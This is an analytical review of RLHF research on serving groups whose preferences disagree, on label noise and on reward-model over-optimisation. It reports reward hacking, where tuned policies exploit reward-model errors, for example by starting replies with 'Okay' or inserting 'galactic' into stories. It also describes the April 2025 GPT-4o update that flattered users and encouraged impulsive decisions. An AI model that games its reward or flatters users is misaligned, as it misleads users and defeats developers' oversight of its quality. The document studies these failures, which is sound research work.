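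Human ratings collected by Zou and colleagues show that a method can greatly improve answers to the worst prompts while barely helping the most dissatisfied raters. On the fifth of prompts where raters disagreed most, they compared ordinary best-of-n with DeAL, which uses a reward model to steer an answer while the language model is writing it. DeAL raised the average rating on the worst tenth of these prompts from 6.10 to 7.33. The overall mean rose from 7.62 to 7.99, but the standard deviation across raters also grew, from 1.00 to 1.13, so a rater two standard deviations below the mean would have gained only about 0.1.

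One person can care about several objectives, so raising the lowest-scoring objective may not help the least satisfied person. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) describes earlier work that trained separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. If an answer scores 8 for helpfulness and 4 for harmlessness, replacing it with one that scores 6 on both raises the lowest score by 2 points. It also takes 2 points from anyone who cares only about helpfulness, who may already be the least satisfied user. *Projection Optimization* (2025) lets each group combine the objectives in its own way, and then combines the groups.

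### What the MaxMin-RLHF theorem proves

The best-known attempt to protect badly served groups comes from Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*. They begin with what they call an impossibility result for RLHF with a single reward. They divide the population into groups, each with its own Bradley–Terry model, and define a group's alignment gap as the difference between what it would get from a policy tuned only for that group and what it gets from ordinary RLHF. Both amounts include the usual KL penalty. For group $u$, the theorem states

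$$\text{gap}_u \;\geq\; \frac{\lambda}{64\,\beta^2 L D^2}\;\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)$$

Here $\eta_u$ is the group's share of the population and $\beta$ is the weight on the KL penalty. The constants $\lambda$, $L$ and $D$ describe the policy and the answer features that the rewards depend on. The number $\epsilon$ measures how distinctive the group is. It equals the distance between this group's preferences and those of some comparison group, minus the largest distance between any other group's preferences and those of the same comparison group.

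The theorem assumes unlimited data, rewards that are linear in the features, and one group that is more distinctive than all the others. It also assumes that a single Bradley–Terry score can reproduce the pooled votes exactly, which it could not do in the earlier example with three answers. The formula mistakenly leaves $\epsilon(1-\eta_u)$ unsquared, although the last step of the proof squares the difference between the two sets of reward parameters. Neither factor exceeds 1, so the corrected bound is smaller, though still positive.

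Group size matters less in this formula than the paper's discussion suggests. Shrinking a group from 20% of the population to 1% raises $1-\eta_u$ only from 0.80 to 0.99. The bound depends mostly on how unusual the group's preferences are.

The theorem compares RLHF with a standard that no single policy could meet. In the example with two types of user, each type could score 1 under a policy made only for it. Any shared policy leaves the two types short by a total of 1, so at least one is short by 0.5 or more. This is true of ordinary RLHF and also of a policy that maximises the lowest group's satisfaction. The theorem therefore shows that one policy can't be ideal for groups that want different things, but not that maximising the mean is a mistake.

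### Maximising the lowest group's reward

Chakraborty and colleagues propose a different objective:

$$\max_\pi \; \min_u \; \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where $r_u$ is group $u$'s reward. Developers rarely know the groups in advance, so the method first has to find them. It starts with several reward models and assigns each annotator to the one that makes that annotator's choices most probable. It then retrains each model on its assigned annotators and repeats both steps until the assignments settle. This requires knowing which annotator made each choice, and someone has to decide how many groups to look for. During reinforcement learning, the algorithm repeatedly finds the group with the lowest average reward under the current policy and updates the policy to raise that group's reward.

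How much the average reward falls when a policy maximises the lowest group average instead depends on which answers are available. Suppose 80% of people get 1 from answer X and 0 from answer Y, and the other 20% get the reverse. Without a KL penalty, maximising the mean always gives X, for an average of 0.8. The max-min policy gives each answer half the time, so both groups average 0.5, but each answer still gives one group 0. If a third answer gives everyone 0.7, the max-min policy always chooses it, and the average drops only to 0.7.

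Comparing the groups' rewards is also a problem because Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero, so shifting all of one group's scores can change which group has the lowest reward. The method therefore needs a common zero point, which comparisons can't provide. One option is to measure each group's gain over the starting policy, but this protects the group that has gained least, which may not be the worst-off group.

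In a small test, Chakraborty and colleagues tuned GPT-2, an early language model, to write film reviews. In the preference data, 80% of the simulated annotators wanted positive reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while the max-min version produced reviews that were both positive and short. This is an easy case because the two preferences don't conflict.

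In the larger test, which used a model with 7 billion parameters, GPT-4 simulated annotators from two groups with opposite preferences. As the groups became more unequal in size, the single reward model got worse at predicting the smaller group's choices. With equal groups, it predicted one group's choices correctly 67% of the time and the other's 70% of the time. At ten to one, its accuracy was 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority, so it favoured the answer the minority liked less more than half the time.

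The next table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the tuned model's answers to the untuned model's when judging by the first group's preferences and then by the second's.

| | Simple / expert-level | Concise / thorough | Friendly / unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 57.5% / 60.0% | 54.5% / 56.0% | 57.8% / 55.6% |
| Single reward, equal groups | 56.0% / 52.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 55.9% / 52.6% |
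| Single reward, ten to one | 55.1% / 45.1% | 54.0% / 46.0% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

The max-min model did better for both groups in every pair, with no visible loss to the majority. But its advantage over the bottom row overstates the effect of the objective. The middle row is the fairer comparison, because the team says it trained the group reward models on evenly split users. There the advantage is 1 to 8 points. Each win rate comes from only 50 instructions, so its standard error is about 7 points.

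Later work finds more of a trade-off. *APPA* (2026) reports that averaging across groups systematically underserves the worst-off groups, while maximising the lowest group's score lowers overall alignment. Its method gives more weight to groups that have done badly so far. On data from opinion surveys, the method improved the worst group's alignment by up to 28% over averaging, and in most configurations it kept overall alignment higher than maximising the lowest score did.

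The gap between the average and the worst off isn't always wide. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) measures how well tuned models serve role-played personas from four regions. With a baseline that had no fairness aim, utility averaged 83% to 84% in every region and was about 79% in the worst-served tail.

### Telling the model which group it is answering

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, also focus on the worst group, but their method skips the reward model. They adapt direct preference optimisation by calculating its loss separately for each group and minimising the largest:

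$$\min_\pi \max_g \; L(\pi, D_g)$$

where $D_g$ is group $g$'s data. Each group has a weight, which the algorithm multiplies by a larger factor when the group's loss is higher, and the weights determine how strongly each group's examples change the policy. The calculation also adjusts for the amount of data, so a group doesn't lose influence just because it is small.

The prompt includes the user's group, so the policy can learn to answer each group differently. Groups therefore compete only for influence over the model's parameters, not over a shared answer as in MaxMin-RLHF. The worst group here is the one whose preferences the model has learned least well, which isn't necessarily the group that loses most from a compromise. The method therefore addresses a somewhat different problem from the one with answers A and B.

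In simulations with two groups, Ramesh and colleagues compared their group-robust method with one that gives more weight to examples from smaller groups. The weighting method helped when the groups differed only in size, but had no effect when they were equal in size and one was harder to learn. The group-robust method lowered the worst group's error in both cases.

Ramesh and colleagues also tuned Gemma-2B, a small open model, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with between 309 and 712 questions per country. Over five runs, their method reduced the worst group's loss and narrowed the gap between the best and worst groups. The algorithm gave extra weight to groups 2 and 5. If the numbering follows the paper's list of countries, these were Egypt and Japan, which had 570 and 712 questions, so the worst-served groups weren't the ones with the least data. They attribute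 the difference to the original model, which was already worse at predicting those groups' answers.

The test counted each country's most popular option as the correct answer, so someone who disagreed with most people in their country had no influence, however well the method served the country as a whole. Any method that protects groups has this limitation, because a group's average can hide a dissatisfied person just as the population's can. Ramesh and colleagues also warn that focusing on the worst group may lower average performance, and that their method offers little when groups are balanced and equally hard to learn.

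### Small groups and unreliable rewards

Maximising the lowest reward would be safer if the developer knew every group's true reward. In practice the rewards are estimates, and a small group usually has the least reliable one. Suppose five groups are equally satisfied. The estimates for four have a standard error of 0.1, and the estimate for the fifth, a small group, has a standard error of 1. The small group will look worst off 46% of the time, compared with 20% if all estimates were equally reliable. If its true reward is 0.5 lower than the others', another group will still look worst off about 35% of the time.

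When the small group does look worst off, the algorithm optimises the policy against the reward model trained on the least data, which can make the target noisy. The policy can then raise the estimated reward by exploiting that model's errors, as in ordinary over-optimisation. Once the estimate has risen far enough, the algorithm switches to another group, even if the small group's members are no happier.

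Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film-review experiment with different minority shares to test how much group size matters. They found that MaxMin-RLHF needed a minority of about 20% before it came close to treating the two groups equally. In the first of two further experiments with simulated preferences, the minority wanted film reviews that were mainly positive and also short, while the majority cared only about brevity. In the second, the minority wanted detailed, step-by-step solutions to maths problems and the majority wanted brief ones. The table shows the minority's average score under MaxMin-RLHF and under their own method, which learns some features of the reward from all groups together.

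| Minority share | Reviews, max-min | Reviews, shared features | Maths, max-min | Maths, shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

When Mukherjee and colleagues ran the max-min method with the true rewards, the minority scored 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on maths. The objective was the same, so the shortfall in the table comes mainly from errors in the estimated rewards. On reviews, the shortfall shrinks steadily as the minority grows. The maths results are more erratic, with a lower score at 5% than at 1%, so some of the differences are probably due to chance in training. With a minority of 15% or 20%, separate reward models did better on maths than shared features.

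When each group has a separate reward model, the paper's bound on a group's estimation error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N_u}$, where $N_u$ is the number of comparisons from that group. A group with a hundredth of another's data can therefore have ten times the error. Sharing features should help when groups have something in common, such as a liking for correct answers. The paper also gives a bound for shared features that depends only on the total number of comparisons from all groups. That bound can't hold in general, since it would imply an accurate reward for a group that had contributed no comparisons. Even when the features are learned from everyone's comparisons, estimating how much a group values each feature requires comparisons from its own members.

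## How much worse does over-optimisation get when labels disagree?

Most experiments on this question take preference labels from a single model, reverse a random share of them, usually a quarter, and optimise a policy against a reward model trained on the result. These experiments measure how much label noise adds to over-optimisation, but they can't measure what happens when people want different things. One simulation from 2023 varies noise and differences in preference separately, but there seems to be no equivalent with real annotators.

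### What a random flip does to a score

Suppose answer A beats answer B with probability $p$, and an experimenter then flips each label with probability $q$. A keeps its own wins with probability $1-q$ and takes over B's with probability $q$, so its recorded win rate is

$$p' = (1-q)\,p + q\,(1-p) = (1-2q)\,p + q$$

With a quarter of the labels flipped, the fitted Bradley–Terry gaps change as follows.

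| True win rate | Recorded win rate | Gap without flips | Gap with flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55% | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| 75% | 62.5% | 1.10 | 0.51 |
| 90% | 70% | 2.20 | 0.85 |
| 99% | 74.5% | 4.60 | 1.07 |
| 100% | 75% | no limit | 1.10 |

Even complete certainty now produces a gap of only ln 3, or 1.10. But $p'$ still rises with $p$ as long as $q$ is below one half, so with unlimited data the order of the answers doesn't change. The same holds for average win rates, which determine the ranking when people disagree. In the earlier three-answer example, B's average win rate falls from 65% to 57.5% and A's from 60% to 55%. B still ranks first although A has the higher mean, so the flips neither correct nor worsen the ranking error.

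Flipped labels therefore cause harm because data is limited. When two answers are nearly tied, flipping a quarter of the labels halves the distance between the win rate and 50%, so a developer needs about four times as many comparisons to see which answer is ahead. At a flip rate of 35%, the developer needs about eleven times as many.

Smaller gaps between reward scores also weaken reinforcement learning, because halving every gap has the same effect as doubling the weight on the KL penalty. A clean run and a noisy run with the same penalty weight may therefore optimise the reward by different amounts. Best-of-n doesn't have this problem, since it uses only the order of the scores.

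### Reward models trained on flipped labels

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the 2022 scaling-law experiment with open models, both with clean labels and with 25% of labels flipped. A 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. They trained proxies with 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters, then used them to optimise a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. Best-of-n went up to n = 12,500, and reinforcement learning ran for 3,000 steps.

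The paper flips 25% of labels because human annotators often disagree about that much. But two annotators who each independently flip 25% of their labels would disagree 37.5% of the time. A disagreement rate of 25% would need a flip rate of only about 15%. The simulated noise is still plausible, since the resulting 62.5% agreement is near the bottom of the 60–75% range the paper gives for real annotators.

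The paper plots clean and noisy runs side by side but gives no figure for how much harm flipped labels do on their own. Its most informative statement, in an appendix, is that over-optimisation was hard to observe in best-of-n without flipped labels, even with thousands of samples, so the team used the noisy data to make it visible.

Most of the paper is about reducing the damage with an ensemble, a group of reward models that score every answer. The team trained five on the same labels, changing only the random seed, and compared three ways of combining their scores. Mean optimisation averages them. Worst-case optimisation takes the lowest. Uncertainty-weighted optimisation subtracts a multiple of their variance from the mean. Suppose one of the five reward models badly overrates answer A:

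| | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Answer B | 1.5 from all five | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Mean optimisation picks A, because one large error is enough to raise the average, while the two more cautious rules pick B.

In best-of-n with the 44-million-parameter proxies, ensembles raised the final gold score over a single reward model by up to about 30% when labels were clean and up to about 75% when a quarter were flipped. With flipped labels, mean optimisation still over-optimised, but the two cautious rules did not. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules prevented over-optimisation only with a small KL penalty, weighted at 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which restricted the policy so much that its final quality fell.

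The jump from 30% to 75% makes noise look very important, but those percentages depend on how badly the single reward model did. The paper also reports how often the ensemble's answer had a higher gold score than the single model's answer to the same prompt. Here are the figures for uncertainty-weighted optimisation:

| Proxy size | Labels flipped | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
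| 44 million | none | 57.2% | 60.2% |
| 44 million | 25% | 58.2% | 63.0% |
| 7 million | 25% | 61.3% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 25% | 73.8% | 63.1% |

For the 44-million-parameter proxies, flipping labels raised the ensemble's advantage by only 1 to 3 points. The choice of rule also mattered little by this measure, since mean optimisation won 57.8% of best-of-n comparisons with flipped labels. One possible explanation is that single reward models fail badly on a minority of prompts, which would lower their average score without causing them to lose many more comparisons.

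The sample answers fit that explanation. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, a policy tuned against a single reward model named the right airport, then kept repeating that it was a major hub for a variety of airlines. Policies tuned with the cautious rules didn't repeat themselves, but one wrongly placed the airport about 43 miles from the city and another about 70 miles east of it. An ensemble can catch an error only if its members score it differently, and none of these reward models could check a distance.

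For the same reason, an ensemble like this can't detect divided opinion. If 60% of annotators prefer the short necklace answer, all five reward models can learn the same gap of 0.41, which leaves no variance between the models to penalise. Penalising the spread of people's ratings is a different method.

### Averaging the weights instead

In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) give a better idea of what flipped labels do by themselves. They trained small reward models to judge summaries of Reddit posts, using labels from a larger language model, and tested them on 92,000 comparisons of summaries from unfamiliar policies. The reward models in their plots chose correctly about 76% of the time after training on clean labels and about 71% with a quarter of the training labels swapped.

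The reward models also memorised some of the swapped labels. They predicted the wrong label on 45% to 49% of the swapped training examples. They were right on about 77% of fresh examples from the same source, so without memorisation they should have predicted the wrong label on only about 23% of the swapped ones.

The team then used the reward models for reinforcement learning and tracked quality with a larger "control" reward model. The main clean runs use a KL penalty weight of 0.003 and the main noisy runs use 0.01, so their curves aren't directly comparable. But an appendix includes clean runs at 0.01, where the best control score was around 10 with clean labels and around 7 with swapped ones.

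Some of this difference may come from weaker optimisation. The clean runs reached a KL divergence of up to about 700, while the noisy runs stayed below about 200. The noisy runs stopped earlier, after 10,000 steps instead of 17,500, but smaller score gaps would also have slowed them down. The experiment suggests that heavy label noise lowers quality considerably, but it does not show how much of the loss comes from the policy exploiting errors.

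WARM's remedy is to average the reward models' weights, the numbers inside each network, into one model. This works because all the networks start from the same pre-trained model. In a simplified theoretical setting, a feature that a fraction $p$ of training runs learn has influence $p$ in an ordinary ensemble and $p^2$ in the weight-averaged model. A feature that every run learns keeps its full influence, while the influence of one that a tenth of runs learn drops from 0.1 to 0.01. Quirks that help a run memorise a flipped label are usually learned by few runs, so weight averaging reduces their influence.

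In the tests with swapped labels, weight averaging memorised fewer of the wrong labels than an ordinary ensemble and was slightly more accurate on unfamiliar summaries. The paper's best-known result, a 79.4% win rate over a policy tuned with a single reward model, comes from clean labels, so it doesn't measure how well the method handles noise. Ramé and colleagues also note that if every reward model relies on summary length, the averaged model probably will too. A bias that most annotators share survives averaging for the same reason.

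### How much do retrained reward models differ?

Both methods depend on reward models making different mistakes after training on the same data. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten copies of a reward model's final layer on about 50,000 comparisons and scored the preferred answers in four standard test sets. The median variance across the ten scores was above 3.81 in every set, which is a standard deviation of about 2. On the Bradley–Terry scale, if two answers have equal scores, adding 2 points to one raises its predicted chance of being preferred from 50% to 88%.

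A constant difference between reward models would be harmless because it wouldn't affect any ranking. The team therefore checked the difference in reward between the preferred and rejected answers, which also varied substantially across models.

3.81 isn't a reliable estimate of the spread under full retraining. All ten copies shared one frozen network, so they couldn't differ in how they represented the text, which could make the estimate too low. It could also be too high, because nine of the ten final layers were new and trained for only half a pass through the data at a low learning rate, so some of the spread may be left over from their random starting values. The team also didn't vary the labels, so the result shows that a score can be unstable, but not that annotators' disagreement caused it.

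Coste and colleagues also found that, among single reward models trained on clean labels, the one with the worst validation loss (a standard measure of error on held-out comparisons) did not over-optimise, while others with a better loss did. A developer who trains only one reward model therefore can't tell from its validation loss whether it will over-optimise.

Banerjee and colleagues tuned GPT-2 eighty times against the average of the ten scores to see how often an unstable score does harm. When scored by a larger reward model, 29% of the tuned policies were no better than the starting one. When they strengthened the KL penalty on answers whose scores varied most, that share fell to 5%, and average quality did not change significantly.

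A similar test was meant to represent a diverse public. A language model estimated the range of scores that different people might give a text for its aesthetic value. Training used a random number from that range as the reward, and evaluation used the midpoint. Across six combinations of models, between 18% and 48% of the ordinary tuned policies failed to beat the starting one. If tuning had changed nothing, about half the policies would fall below the starting average by chance, so the 48% figure is less alarming than it looks. The test also defines the midpoint as the correct answer, so differences of opinion can make the reward noisy but can't make the target wrong.

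### Separating disagreement from noise

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, came closest to the experiment needed to answer this question. They built a pool of 13 simulated annotators by giving different prompts to three language models: GPT-4, ChatGPT and the older Davinci003. They then trained reward models on labels from either the pool or a single GPT-4 annotator, with or without flipping 25% of the labels. For each of the four combinations, they used best-of-n to select answers and measured how often simulated annotators preferred them to Davinci003's.

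| | No added flips | 25% of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator | win rate keeps rising | seems to over-optimise |
| Thirteen annotators | win rate keeps rising | over-optimises most |

Switching from one annotator to thirteen different ones produced no decline when no labels were flipped, but made the decline somewhat worse when some were. Dubois and colleagues conclude that label noise causes most of the effect. Of the flip rates they tried, 25% was the lowest that produced over-optimisation, while 17.5% did not.

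This is the best available evidence that disagreement adds little to over-optimisation by itself, but it has several weaknesses. The conditions differed in the amount of inconsistency as well as its source. The paper measures how often one label departs from the majority of three others, and the pool without flips scored 0.26. A perfectly stable annotator with 25% of labels flipped would score about 0.33, so flips may have looked more harmful partly because that condition had more inconsistency. For comparison, human annotators scored 0.35, and the pool with flips scored 0.43.

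The pool's disagreement has little to do with values. Most of it came from differences between the three underlying language models, and only two of the thirteen annotators were told to prefer something specific, one long answers and the other short answers. The annotators' verdicts were also sampled with some randomness, so the pool contained some label noise even without flips.

The experiment's most important limitation is that it measures success by average win rate, which ignores how strongly annotators feel. An answer that most annotators slightly prefer would count as a success even if it badly fails a few. The experiment could therefore show whether the target was noisy, but not whether it was wrong or whether outcomes were unequal across annotators.

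Training on human labels also led to over-optimisation. Those labels came from 16 crowdworkers who had agreed with the researchers more than 70% of the time in a qualifying test, and nobody measured how much of their remaining disagreement was noise.

Human judges also evaluated some of the tuned policies. Before tuning, they preferred the policy's answers to Davinci003's 44% of the time. Reinforcement learning with labels from the single GPT-4 annotator raised this to 50%, and with human labels to 55%. With the pool and flips it was 43%, no better than before tuning. Human win rates in the paper have standard errors of about 1.7 points, so the 7-point gap between the two simulators is probably real, but it combines the effects of flips and multiple annotators.

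### What uniform flips leave out

Randomly flipping labels remains common in newer work. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, a February 2026 paper, flips a fixed proportion of labels to represent annotations that are "noisy, subjective, or contradictory". A uniform flip rate represents noise well, but it represents subjective preferences less well because people disagree much more about some answers than others.

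The earlier example showed that unequal spreads can change the ranking even with unlimited data. Flipping labels at different rates can do the same. Suppose A beats a common rival 90% of the time and B beats it 80% of the time. If an experimenter flips 25% of the labels in A's comparisons but only 5% in B's, the recorded rates become 70% and 77%, so B ranks above A.

*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) allows for this by letting the probability of a flip depend on the prompt and the two answers. But it still assumes that everyone shares one underlying set of preferences, which outside factors then corrupt, so it would treat genuinely different tastes as errors.

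Flips can also favour one side. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) gives a formula with a separate error rate for each direction. For example, suppose annotators who prefer the shorter answer mistakenly choose the longer one 30% of the time, perhaps because it looks more thorough, while the opposite mistake happens 10% of the time. If a fraction $p$ prefer the shorter answer, its recorded win rate is

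$$p' = 0.7\,p + 0.1\,(1-p) = 0.1 + 0.6\,p$$

Two-thirds of annotators must then prefer the shorter answer for it to win half the comparisons. More data wouldn't correct this, so the label noise results in a wrong target.

Studies of real annotators avoid these simplifications, but they haven't measured over-optimisation. *RE-PO* (2025) estimated how reliable each of MultiPref's 227 annotators was and gave less weight to labels it judged unreliable. On AlpacaEval, where a language model compares answers, this raised the length-corrected win rate from 36.7% to 41.1% for one model and from 28.8% to 31.8% for another. Such a method can rate both careless annotators and consistent annotators with unusual tastes as unreliable, so the gains don't show which kind of disagreement had made the results worse.

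Ghafouri and colleagues left open whether filtering out inconsistent annotators improves a reward model. They found that annotators' demographics, ideology and psychological traits explained almost none of their inconsistency, so a developer couldn't screen for it in advance.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) offers a hint that reward-model scores are less accurate where people disagree. Across all its examples, the scores had a correlation of 0.33 with average human ratings. On the subsets where pairs of annotators disagreed most, the correlation ranged from about 0.34 to almost zero. Some of the drop could be a statistical side effect. If the disputed answers all have middling average ratings, there is little variation for a score to predict.

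To answer this question properly, researchers would have to vary how much real annotators disagree while holding their label noise constant, then optimise a policy and measure average satisfaction. No published experiment seems to have done this, and it would require repeat judgements from the same annotators.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Deployed systems provide vivid examples of over-optimisation but are poor tests of its cause. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later and described the episode in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published in May.

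According to that account, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that the changes as a whole had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It thought user ratings had probably made the problem worse, because they can favour agreeable answers. Offline evaluations and a trial with a small share of users had looked good, although some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off.

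The same update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI thought that several changes might have contributed in combination. It published no test that removed them one at a time, so we don't know how much the averaging of millions of ratings contributed.

Thumbs ratings also do not directly measure disagreement, because each user normally rates an answer in their own conversation. The explanation does not require disagreement either. If every user enjoyed flattery in the moment and regretted it later, the ratings would be unanimous and would still reward the wrong behaviour. The problem would then be what the ratings measured, regardless of how the developer combined them.

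### Preference reward models in 2026

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, October 2026) provides a controlled example. The researchers tuned a 35-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on clinical counselling and, in a separate run, on creative writing. Both runs used ordinary Bradley–Terry reward models, the first trained on clinical psychologists' preferences and the second on people's preferences between stories. Each run also used an external benchmark to estimate quality.

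| | Best benchmark score | Score after 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling, with evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Creative writing, reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Creative writing, with evolving penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

With the reward model alone, the proxy score kept rising while the benchmark score rose and then fell. By the end, about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", up from almost none at the start. Nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

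Nothing suggests that annotators disagreed about either habit. A psychologist comparing two replies has no reason to object to one "Okay", and a reader may enjoy one galactic story. The repetition is visible only across many answers, so annotators who compare answers to one prompt at a time never see it. The policy could learn to repeat itself even if they agreed on every pair.

The evolving penalties address such habits during training. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 recent answers with their scores and may add to a list a description of one bad habit that the reward model seems to encourage. A second language model then checks every new answer for the listed habits, and the policy loses half a point for each match. In both tasks, this gave a lower proxy score and a higher benchmark score.

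GLM 5.2, the model that wrote the penalties, also judged the counselling benchmark, so it may have favoured answers free of the habits it had listed. The decline without penalties doesn't depend on that choice of judge, since the score still fell from 3.85 to 3.54 with a different one.

The team also tested whether better preference data would solve the problem. They built about 15,000 new comparisons in which the preferred reply avoided the listed habits and the rejected one showed at least one of them. They then retrained the counselling reward model on these and the original comparisons, which numbered roughly 30,000. Its accuracy on held-out comparisons rose only from 78.5% to 78.6%, and optimising against it produced the same rise and fall, mostly through new habits.

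Because of such failures, developers now use preference reward models for fewer kinds of task. Baldo and colleagues describe checkable rewards as the new standard and say these rewards allow much longer optimisation. For open-ended tasks, some developers replace the preference model with a rubric, a written list of criteria that a language model applies to each answer. A rubric covers only the criteria its writers thought to include, so Baldo and colleagues still see a use for learned preferences in counselling and fiction.

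Rubrics don't remove disagreement between people either. Baldo and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which psychiatrists calibrated how they applied a shared rubric, used it to rate language models' answers, and still agreed poorly.

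## Can a reward model tell where people disagree?

A developer who knew which answers divide people could collect more ratings of them, drop them from training or handle them separately. Asking several annotators about every answer is expensive, so it would help if the reward model could identify the divisive ones. Ordinary reward models can't, but some newer ones can to a limited degree because they predict a spread of scores for each answer.

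### Scores on contested pairs

Zhang and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, using either the majority label for each pair or every annotator's label. They then took about 500 unseen pairs from each dataset and measured how strongly each model favoured the answer it scored higher. For Bradley–Terry models, they used the predicted probability that this answer wins, which can't be below 0.5. They also trained regression models to predict annotators' 1-to-5 helpfulness ratings, and for these they used the difference between the two predicted ratings.

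| | Agreed preference | Agreed tie | Contested | Strongly contested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 0.786 | 0.663 | 0.798 | 0.820 |
| MultiPref, Bradley–Terry, individual labels | 0.669 | 0.580 | 0.663 | 0.690 |
| HelpSteer2, Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 0.751 | 0.673 | 0.722 | 0.731 |
| HelpSteer2, Bradley–Terry, individual labels | 0.718 | 0.631 | 0.678 | 0.694 |
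| HelpSteer2, regression, majority labels | 0.811 | 0.412 | 0.706 | 0.834 |
| HelpSteer2, regression, individual labels | 0.676 | 0.340 | 0.573 | 0.692 |

A preference counts as agreed if no annotator chose the answer the majority rejected. A pair is strongly contested if some annotators significantly preferred one answer and others significantly preferred the other.

The scores do reflect ties, since the gap between the two answers' scores is smallest in every row when most annotators called the answers equal. But the gap for contested pairs is nearly as large as for agreed pairs, and sometimes larger. In every row, it is larger for strongly contested pairs than for contested pairs as a whole. A plausible reason is that people disagree strongly only when two answers differ a lot, and a big difference in length or layout also changes the score.

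Training on individual labels lowers the predicted probabilities but doesn't separate contested pairs from agreed ones. In theory, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to every vote gives a 60–40 pair a probability of 0.6 and a unanimous pair a probability near 1. On MultiPref, it gave contested pairs 0.663 on average, which may be about right, but it gave agreed pairs only 0.669. The theory describes pairs whose votes are in the training data. For a new pair, the network has to predict from the text alone whether people will disagree, and these networks hadn't learned to do that.

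*Beyond the Binary* (2024) blames the training loss, which pushes the two scores apart even when users legitimately disagree.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a small gap could warn of disagreement. They measured this by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen contested pair gets a stronger warning than a randomly chosen uncontested one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their single-score models scored between 0.438 and 0.489. Two large public reward models also scored below 0.5, with 0.494 for Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model and 0.400 for Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter Nemotron.

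Language models acting as judges have the same problem. On MultiPref, a judge prompted to compare two answers picked a winner for 73.8% of contested pairs and 73.1% of agreed ones. On HelpSteer2, it picked a winner slightly less often for contested pairs (57.3%) than for agreed ones (64.6%).

### An uncertain score is not a divided public

The reward models in an ensemble can agree about a pair of responses that divides people. Collecting more votes brings the models' scores closer together, even though people remain just as divided. On a pair that splits 60–40, the fitted reward gap has a standard error of about 0.91 with five votes and 0.02 with 10,000.

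Copies of a reward model can also disagree where people agree. They may give very different scores to a poem in an unusual form that every reader would enjoy, because the training data contained nothing like it. More data of the right kind would bring those scores closer together, but it would not reduce disagreement between people, so a reward model can predict that disagreement only if its training objective includes it.

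### Predicting a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning for this purpose. In its mean-and-variance form, the network gives each answer a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and treats the satisfaction of a randomly chosen person as a draw from that normal distribution. If the draws for two answers are independent, the training loss when an annotator chooses A over B is

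$$L = -\log \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. With a gap of 1 between the means, A wins 92% of the time if both standard deviations are 0.5, and 64% of the time if both are 2. A Bradley–Terry model can fit a close vote only by moving the scores together, whereas this one can also keep the means apart and widen the spreads.

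The categorical form replaces the normal curve with a probability for each of several score levels, so it can represent two opposed camps. If half of people would give an answer 1 and half would give it 5, the mean is 3, the same as for an answer that everyone rates at 3, but the predicted probabilities are different. A normal distribution could match the first answer's mean and standard deviation, but it would wrongly predict that most scores fall between these two extremes.

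To summarise a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues use the share of variance that the visible text explains:

$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mu)}{\mathrm{Var}(\mu) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}$$

where the variance and the average are taken over answers. If the predicted means have a variance of 3 and the average predicted variance within an answer is 1, $r^2$ is 0.75. A low value suggests that something outside the text, such as who was judging, had a large effect on the labels.

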